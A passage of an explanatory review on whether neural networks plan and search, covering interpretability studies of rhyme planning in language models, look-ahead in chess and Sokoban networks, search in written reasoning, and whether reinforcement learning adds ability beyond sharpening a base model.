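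To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, then had the model supply that word while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the earlier words of the steered line to set up the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original, but it succeeded about equally often with both. In the larger models, features marking the approaching end of a line seem to make the model retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line when it is needed.

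Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families, and changed the planned rhyme by adding a steering vector to the activations at a single token. To change a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, the vector is

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

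where each x̄ is the average activation at the end of first lines with that rhyme. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original one had without steering. The words before it changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model had no sign that it was finishing a rhyme. All the models still chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have contained clues to the rhyme.

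Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement, but their tests differed. Maar and colleagues test whether a line favors its rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether it adds anything when the model can still see the first line and is already being pushed toward the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's average also includes many lines where the steering had failed, and there is no reason to expect those lines to suit the new rhyme. Their rule for identifying rhyme features also missed some, whereas a steering vector includes any average difference between the two groups of lines, even one that nobody can name.

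The two papers' findings differ less than their conclusions. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. These heads usually affected the output only towards the end of the line. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active shortly before the word appeared. When they boosted such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes produced whole phrases like "in the night". A model that prepared the last few words in this way would pass Maar and colleagues' test without having planned the whole line.

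The two studies' findings on articles are also compatible. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, steering a model towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" shifted its use of "a" and "an" towards the article that fits the new answer, in all 23 models. A small model can show such a shift and still write "a" far too often, as Hanna and Ameisen's did.

### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

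Maar and colleagues mostly steered at the last word of the first line. Steering there may only change which sound the model takes that line to end with, and the model could later rhyme by looking back at that sound, without having chosen anything in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore compared the rhyme word with the line break after it in 14 models from three families.

Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well in the largest models of all three families. Ma and Rui then patched activations between lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other line's rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one token:

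| Model | Weights | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information at the line break. Around its 30th layer, five attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and the model then relies on the copy. The other models keep using the rhyme word itself. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the results varied a lot between pairs, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for this to explain. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked in this model and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

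So a probe at the line break would have falsely suggested that a Llama model with 70 billion weights has the same kind of plan as Gemma. The results show that the other models don't choose a rhyme at the line break and then work from that choice, the way Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to. They could still plan backward, since the sound of the rhyme word could influence the whole second line.

### How far ahead the plans reach

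Outside poetry, the signs of planning fade quickly. Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text as a comparison, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing common words. Probes predicted the rhyme word in couplets far better, even though it comes about eight tokens after the line break on average.

A model sometimes has to prepare over a similar distance when it writes code. In one of Nainani and colleagues' programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The solution sorts by position 1 of each pair, because Python counts from 0. A feature that promoted the "1" was already affecting the output eight tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the program failed its test. This evidence of planning depends on their assumption that a feature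 which promotes "1" represents that number. The feature might instead represent sorting by some key in general, which would also lead to the comma. On other tasks, and sometimes on neighboring tokens of the same task, the model improvised.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues trained small models on an invented grammar and on path puzzles in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025). They compressed the models' activations into short codes and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. In the grammar task, the activations before the first output token shared only about a fifth as much information with the activations ten tokens later as with those at the first token. In the shorter path puzzles, the activations before the first output token shared more information with those at the second intermediate point than with those at the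 first, which could mean that the model works backward from the goal. How far ahead a model prepares therefore seems to depend on how much doing so helps with the task.

The same study tested whether the models represent routes they don't take. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When an ordinary next-token model solved a short puzzle, its activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy. On longer puzzles, the ratio was 1.45. For models trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratios were 6.3 on short puzzles and 1.8 on longer ones.

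A ratio above one shows that the model distinguishes the other correct route from the decoy, but not why. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possibilities: the activations may encode how the parts of the puzzle are connected, the model may have computed where each route leads, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer. A network that only marked which points connect to the goal would pass this test without comparing routes. Both routes were also correct, so the task gave no reason to prefer either.

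Some of this planning comes from pretraining. Maar and colleagues found it in base models too, though instruction tuning usually strengthened it. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B also planned when writing code, but less successfully than the tuned version.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training does little to encourage planning far ahead, because the network always receives the correct earlier words. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives "an" when it predicts the next word. They think training a model on its own outputs may encourage planning more, because it no longer receives these corrections.

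### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Chess makes it easier to tell what a plan would look like. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's network without the engine's search. The network processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes tokens, so researchers can study what the activations on a particular square do.

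The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on the h4 square should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activations on the changed board into its run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where White's second move would land reduced the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability p of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and any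 changed squares, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

One attention head often carried information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Zeroing the single number that controls this link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe also predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy.

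This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only for the kind of puzzle where one would expect it. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. It also considers more than one sequence of moves, though this varies a lot between positions.

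The network can look ahead and still not use what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move each layer of Leela's network would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not, even though the signs of look-ahead were present. In 68% of these puzzles, the network replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet move.

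When Sandmann and colleagues had Leela's network evaluate the positions after both moves, it rated the one after the correct move higher in 97% of these puzzles. So the network could evaluate the results correctly but still chose the wrong move. When the researchers changed its activations to put less weight on threats from the opponent, it solved 72% of the puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution.

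Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze, offers evidence of something closer to a full search. Many pushes can't be undone, so planning ahead helps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. They could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its activations, which also influenced those actions. The network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and its plans improved over those first few steps.

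Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that a network trained to play Sokoban forms plans in a way that strongly resembles searching from both ends of a route at once. Changing these plans changed the network's behavior. Nobody had programmed it to search, and its training had rewarded only results.

### How much of this is search

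Holding a target word, shaping text to fit it, and comparing several courses by their results are different achievements. Only the last is outcome-directed search in the full sense:

| Evidence | Holds a later target and uses it | Fits earlier steps to it | Compares courses by their results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height guesses (Yan and colleagues) | Probe only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
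| Qwen-3, "an accountant" (Hanna and Ameisen) | Yes | Yes, one word ahead | Not shown |
| Qwen-3, couplets (Hanna and Ameisen) | Yes, in larger models | Rarely, for short phrases | Not shown |
| 23 models, couplets and articles (Maar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, more weakly in small models | Not shown |
| Gemma-3 27B, line break (Ma and Rui) | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B, code (Nainani and colleagues) | On some tasks | On some tasks | Not shown |
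| Path puzzles (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues) | Information present, use not tested | Not tested | Alternatives present, comparison not tested |
| Leela (Jenner and colleagues, Cruz) | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Among the language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to showing a search, because it had two candidate words ready and switched to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit". But it may have selected "rabbit" first only because carrots are strongly associated with rabbits. To show a search, researchers would have to find an estimate of how well each line would turn out, change that estimate without changing the candidate words, and see whether the model switched. None of these studies did this in a language model.

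The entries for Leela and Sokoban are also less certain than those for holding a target. A network can follow several lines of play without using their outcomes to choose between them, and Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles show that Leela's choice can go against its own evaluation. For Sokoban, the evidence is how closely the network's computation resembles a known search method.

Neither of these stronger cases involves learning from human text. The Sokoban networks learned from rewards, and Leela's network learned to match the moves that a search program had favored. The language models did learn from human text, and researchers found mostly that they can aim for a word and sometimes lead up to it. This is real but limited planning, and a model would need it to be good at imitating people who write poems and programs.

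All these language models are far weaker than the best of 2026. Both forward and backward planning increased with model size in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, and Ma and Rui found a working plan at the line break only in the largest Gemma-3 model. Larger models may therefore plan further ahead. That wouldn't show that they compare outcomes, because a network could become much better at preparing for one target without evaluating another.

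## Search carried out in written reasoning

A language model that reasons in writing can use the text to compare options by their results. It writes down a step, works out where the step leads, and reads the result before it continues. Researchers have not yet shown a language model making this comparison inside the network.

### A puzzle with four numbers

Much of this research uses Countdown, a number puzzle named after a television game show. The solver has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the given numbers, using each of them once. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. They describe four habits that make written reasoning more like a search:

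- **Subgoal setting** breaks the problem into smaller ones.
- **Verification** checks a result.
- **Backtracking** drops an approach that isn't working and returns to an earlier point.
- **Backward chaining** starts from the goal and asks what would lead to it.

The table shows how a solver might use all four. The last column uses an idea from *ChainSearch* (2026), a test for reasoning models that marks the points from which a solver can't reach the target without backtracking.

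| Written step | What the solver is doing | Can 32 still be reached without backing up? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32 | Trying a route | No |
| "But that leaves out 30." | Verification | No |
| "Start again." | Backtracking | Yes |
| "32 is 8 × 4." | Backward chaining | Yes |
| "So I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3." | Subgoal setting | Yes |
| 30 − 25 = 5 | Trying a route | Yes |
| 5 × 3 = 15 | Trying a route | No |
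| "15 isn't 8." | Verification | No |
| "Go back to 5." | Backtracking | Yes |
| 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32 | Trying a route | Reached |
| "That uses all four numbers." | Verification | Reached |

Working backward saves a lot of effort here. There are six ways to pick the first two numbers and six ways to combine them, so the first step has 36 possibilities. The second has 18 and the last has 6, which makes 3,888 sequences in total. Once the solver decides to finish by multiplying by 4, only 18 × 6 = 108 remain.

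This counts as an outcome-directed search because verdicts such as "15 isn't 8" decide what the solver tries next.

### Where the habits come from

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models with 3 billion weights, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown, using the same reinforcement learning for each. Both played poorly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. From about step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate as it began to verify and backtrack more often. Llama rarely did either at any stage.

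Qwen had used all four habits more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed Llama's habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, and briefly trained Llama to imitate them before reinforcement learning. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had if the solutions included backtracking. Solutions of the same length filled with placeholder tokens didn't help, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement.

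In another version, every example displayed the right habits but ended in a wrong answer. Llama still did as well as when it had learned from correct solutions. It had evidently learned a method from the examples, then learned to use it successfully through the later rewards. When the examples contained all four habits, the rewards made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common.

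Models can also learn these habits from ordinary pretraining text. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical writing and found that backtracking and verification were rare. They then selected documents rich in the four habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen. Llama showed only limited improvement when trained on a control set, rewritten in the same way from documents with little sign of the habits.

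This is good evidence that a model needs some tendency to search before rewards can strengthen that tendency, at least in small models playing one game.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar development in a much larger model. DeepSeek-AI asked three experts for words that suggest reflection and counted how often ten of them, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", appeared in R1-Zero's answers. The total rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

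The model wasn't imitating worked examples at this stage, so the rewards must have caused the increase. But the answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, which would raise the count even if reflection took up no more of the text than before. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an answer, and the answers became much longer. The counted words also include "but" and "however", which people often use without reconsidering anything. The count therefore shows that reflective language increased, but it is weak evidence of how much the model reconsidered.

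*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of answers from DeepSeek-V3, which reasons without backtracking, and DeepSeek-R1, which backtracks. When their answers were made to begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the models consistently backtracked, wrote more and did better at mathematics. On factual questions, backtracking made them worse, and they did better with a more direct answer beginning with "To". By default, the models often used the wrong style for the question. They seem to have learned two styles of writing, and which one they used could depend more on the first word than on whether the problem called for a search.

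### Learning when to use a habit

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to separate reasoning habits from the skill of using them at the right time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), they sorted reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 categories based on the models' activations. For each category, they found a steering vector that makes the base model produce that kind of step.

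They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where their predictions for the next token differ, the program uses the reasoning model's activations to choose the category of the next step and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been able to carry out most of the steps.

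The result depended on how the reasoning model had learned. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered on average about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on three sets of mathematics problems. For five models that had learned from examples of written reasoning, four of them from DeepSeek-R1's, the average was about 11%. The following scores, on a set of 500 competition problems, are for three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

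| Reasoning model | Learned from | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Rewards | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | DeepSeek-R1's answers | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Examples, then rewards | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

In the hybrids for the four reward-trained models, the program steered only about 5–12% of tokens. Both the vectors and the choice of category mattered. Choosing the category at random cut the recovery from 77% to 20–28% in the two pairs tested, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

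Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while training on another model's reasoning teaches it new kinds of steps. If so, models learn new methods mainly by imitation, the reverse of what one might expect. But the researchers acknowledge that the low recovery for models trained on another model's reasoning could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

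Deciding when to backtrack is the hard part of backtracking, because it requires recognizing that the current route has failed. Writing "go back to 5" is easy after that. In the hybrid, the reasoning model makes this judgment at every disputed token and passes it to the base model. The experiment is therefore consistent with a base model that can take every step of a search but evaluates its own progress poorly, and reward training may have taught that skill. Whether such training also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before is a separate question.

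### How well models search

A good search covers every possibility without repeating any. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) call an exploration systematic if it takes only allowed steps, reaches a solution, and includes no unnecessary steps. Dead ends count as useful if they rule something out.

They show with a simple model why a careless search can look good on easy problems. Suppose that a solution lies d decisions deep in a tree of choices, that there are m solutions, and that at each decision the solver has a chance q of not overlooking the branch that leads to a given solution. The chance of finding at least one is

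$$p = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With ten solutions and q = 0.95, a solver succeeds more than 99.9% of the time at a depth of 10, 57% of the time at a depth of 50, and 6% at a depth of 100. A test with only shallow problems wouldn't reveal this weakness.

Lu and colleagues found that real models often repeat failed attempts and miss possibilities. One puzzle was to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, which can be solved with 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before giving a correct answer. QwQ-32B alternated between two failed ideas 90 times and reached its token limit. When six models had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, all of them, including OpenAI's o3, left out a growing share as the lists got longer, though the larger models stayed accurate on longer lists than the smaller ones did.

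These are fair criticisms of models from early 2025 and before, but a messy search can still be directed at an outcome. Listing every ordering mostly tests bookkeeping, and a person without a method would also lose track. Few mathematicians would meet the requirement that every step be necessary.

The order in which a model writes its answer can also make a problem harder. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen models on Countdown with rewards and sorted their answers by shape. When the smallest model divided one number by an expression containing the other three, it was right 61% of the time. It was right 77% of the time when it divided a three-number expression by one number, and 88% when it put two numbers on each side. For example, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) has the hardest shape and makes 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. The model has to write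 "8 ÷" before it writes the bracket that makes this a good first step. A model could avoid the problem by working out the bracket first in its chain of thought, but these models often didn't. The model with 7 billion weights was right 80% of the time on the hardest shape.

Models may show fewer visible signs of search as they get better at searching. In the step-by-step spatial puzzles of *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), weaker models often undid their moves and benefited from being able to, while stronger models rarely undid theirs. One explanation is that a strong model's first choice is usually better. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its random search found some chains of thought that were both shorter and more accurate than the model's own, but they were rare, and larger models left less room for improvement. Late in Gandhi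 and colleagues' experiment, reward-trained Qwen also stopped writing comments such as "too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

### Results on planning problems

Planning benchmarks test search more directly. The task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as delivering packages by truck, and a program can check whether the plan works. For decades, computer scientists have written programs called planners that solve these problems by explicit search.

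In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The language models could not use tools, and the planners had 30 minutes per task. The researchers also made a second version of the tasks in which they replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a planner.

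| System | Tasks solved | With names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, including two winners of the competition. It used far more energy and time than the planners, which often need only seconds on one processor core. GPT-5 produced a valid plan for controlling elevators that had 1,729 steps.

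Gemini's results on the scrambled tasks make it unlikely that it was repeating plans it had read. It recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, including a disguised Sokoban puzzle, but it lost only seven tasks in total across the other four.

Solving a planning task doesn't always require search, though. In Blocksworld, where the goal is to rearrange stacks of blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This well-known method always works, and a model that has learned it doesn't need to compare alternatives. The language models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns. In Sokoban, where a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The total score therefore probably reflects both learned methods and search.

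Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave small and medium-sized open models 1,040 questions about planning problems and analyzed which ones each model got right. Two separate abilities explained most of the pattern. One is judging single steps, meaning whether an action is allowed and what it changes. The other is judging the problem as a whole, such as whether a state can ever be reached or what every successful plan must pass through.

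Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. The best-fitting statistical model multiplies the two chances of success, so a language model with a 95% chance on the first and a 30% chance on the second answers correctly only about 29% of the time. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files in which to record the states they had visited, the dead ends and the states still to explore. Seven of the eight models that could use the files properly were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning.

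These findings don't necessarily conflict with Gemini's success. A model can find a plan by finding one route that works, but to show that no plan exists, it has to rule out every route. These models seem much better at finding a solution through written search than at proving that none exists, which fits the trouble Lu and colleagues' models had with complete lists. Model size may also explain part of the difference, since the largest model Huang and colleagues tested had only 27 billion weights.

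### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A chain of thought could look like a search even if the model's answer was fixed before the first word. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test for this by cutting the reasoning off at each point and having the model answer immediately. If its final answer is as probable with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the written steps made no difference. Their measure of causal importance averages the change in this probability over all the cutting points.

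Training Qwen2.5-3B with rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle improved its accuracy, but the causal importance of its written reasoning fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, which is close to none. In one task, which required a series of operations on a grid of numbers, the model got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague restatement of the instructions.

The measure can understate how much the reasoning matters. If a model finds the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, only the first tenth of the cutting points will show a change, so the score can't be much above 0.1 even though those early steps produced the answer. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem with a second test, in which they trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On puzzles where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and too vague for another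 model to follow, answering directly worked as well or slightly better. On the others, reasoning gave an advantage of about 18 percentage points.

Countdown was among the puzzles on which causal importance rose. This makes sense because a small network can hardly go through thousands of combinations in one forward pass, though it can learn shortcuts for some of the other puzzles. The rise also fits the failure of placeholder text in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Rewarding correct answers reinforces whatever produces them, so a model learns to search in writing when that helps and may stop when it finds an easier way. A model that writes out no search may still be searching, since *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found signs of backtracking in a model that reasons without words.

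Imitation can make the written steps matter more. Yu and colleagues took eight puzzles on which the reasoning had barely mattered and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model on explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning's causal importance was about 0.4 with 64 explanations and 0.05 with none. With enough explanations, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Adding a reward for causal importance also made the reasoning matter more but left accuracy about the same.

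A chain of thought can therefore be both imitation and search. Suppose a model learned every habit in the Countdown example from people, including asking what makes 8 and returning to the last useful number. Each token could then be a prediction of what a capable solver would write next. The model would still write out combinations, test them against the target and drop the ones that fail, and it could arrive at an expression nobody had written before. So the fact that it learned these habits from people is no evidence that it is merely repeating solutions it has read.

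## What training on outcomes adds to a pretrained model

If a language model gets its ability from imitating people, outcome-based reinforcement learning should mainly raise the probability of correct answers the model can already give, which researchers call sharpening. If the training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not, then selecting for outcomes adds new ability. Ordinary test scores rise in both cases, so they can't show which has happened.

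### Giving the model many attempts

Researchers compare how many problems the pretrained model and the outcome-trained model solve when they get many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 5% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 60% of its attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, has risen from 3.5% to 30%. But in 100 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving the first problem at least once and an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving the second. Its pass@100 is the average of these, 93%, while the trained model's is 50% because it never solves the second problem.

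Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually make a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 10, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

The test needs a large k because a base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts would usually fail all of 16 attempts and seem unable to solve it. But no number of failures proves that the model would never succeed, and even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts, so the comparison is only informative for values of k that someone could run.

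Lucky guesses also count as successes. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking one at random gives a 23% chance of getting any given problem right within 256 attempts. Guessing helps a base model more than a trained one if the base model's answers vary more. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, since a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

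### Evidence for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt. The researchers also gave each model many attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up with the trained models and then passed them on every mathematics benchmark. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for problems with pictures, where the starting models already had some instruction tuning.

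The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it at several stages:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

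Accuracy went up while the range of solvable problems shrank, as we would expect from sharpening. But after step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on new ones, so the model was mostly getting better at the problems it had practiced. Most of the fall in pass@256 on new problems also came then, and a larger training set might have reduced that fall.

On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model never solved.

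To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model rarely solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, excluding an unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

These judgments may be too generous. The researchers print one of the base model's solutions as an example of correct reasoning. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The items have 195, 367, 562 and 900 owners, which add up to 2,024, but the model uses 1,924. It then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The errors cancel out, so the model gets the right answer, 73.

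Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicts the trained model's answers, using perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token). They found that the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to write, and conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from two problems and because an average over tokens can hide a few decisive choices. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a probability of 1%, they raise the perplexity by less than 5% compared with ten certain tokens, but the chance that the base model makes all ten choices is 10⁻²⁰.

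By contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k. As in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, imitating a stronger model seems to have added more than training on rewards did.

Karan and Du tested sharpening without further training. Their sampler draws whole texts with probability approximately proportional to the fourth power of the probability the base model assigns them. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On programming problems, the sampler reached 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the same reinforcement-trained model, which had been trained only on mathematics. Given many attempts per problem, the sampler also solved about as many problems as the base model, while the trained model solved fewer.

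This gives Byrnes's view some support, because it shows that a base model can do much more mathematics than it does in one ordinary sample. But lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH-500 score to 69.0%, which was about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning. One of the trained models was also a poor comparison. The sampler beat it easily because reinforcement learning had raised its MATH-500 score by less than a point and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

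The sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, so the extra computation is no longer a strong objection. A harder objection to answer is that the method might work only on problems the base model already solves fairly often.

### Changing one token in 25

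In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, with a copy they had trained with rewards. They tested both on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, and removed training problems that duplicated the AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. With 16 attempts at each problem, accuracy was 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. They then changed how the base model writes its answers, to see which changes would produce the same gain.

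Sharpening did not match the trained model, which scored about 23% on both the 2024 and the 2025 problems. Karan and Du's sampler scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most probable token. A variant that resampled only from positions where training was likely to have changed the model scored 9.8% across all 120 problems.

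For three pairs of models, the sampler recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500. This is far less than in Karan and Du's experiments, partly because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain against a base model sampled at temperature 0.6, which already favors probable tokens.

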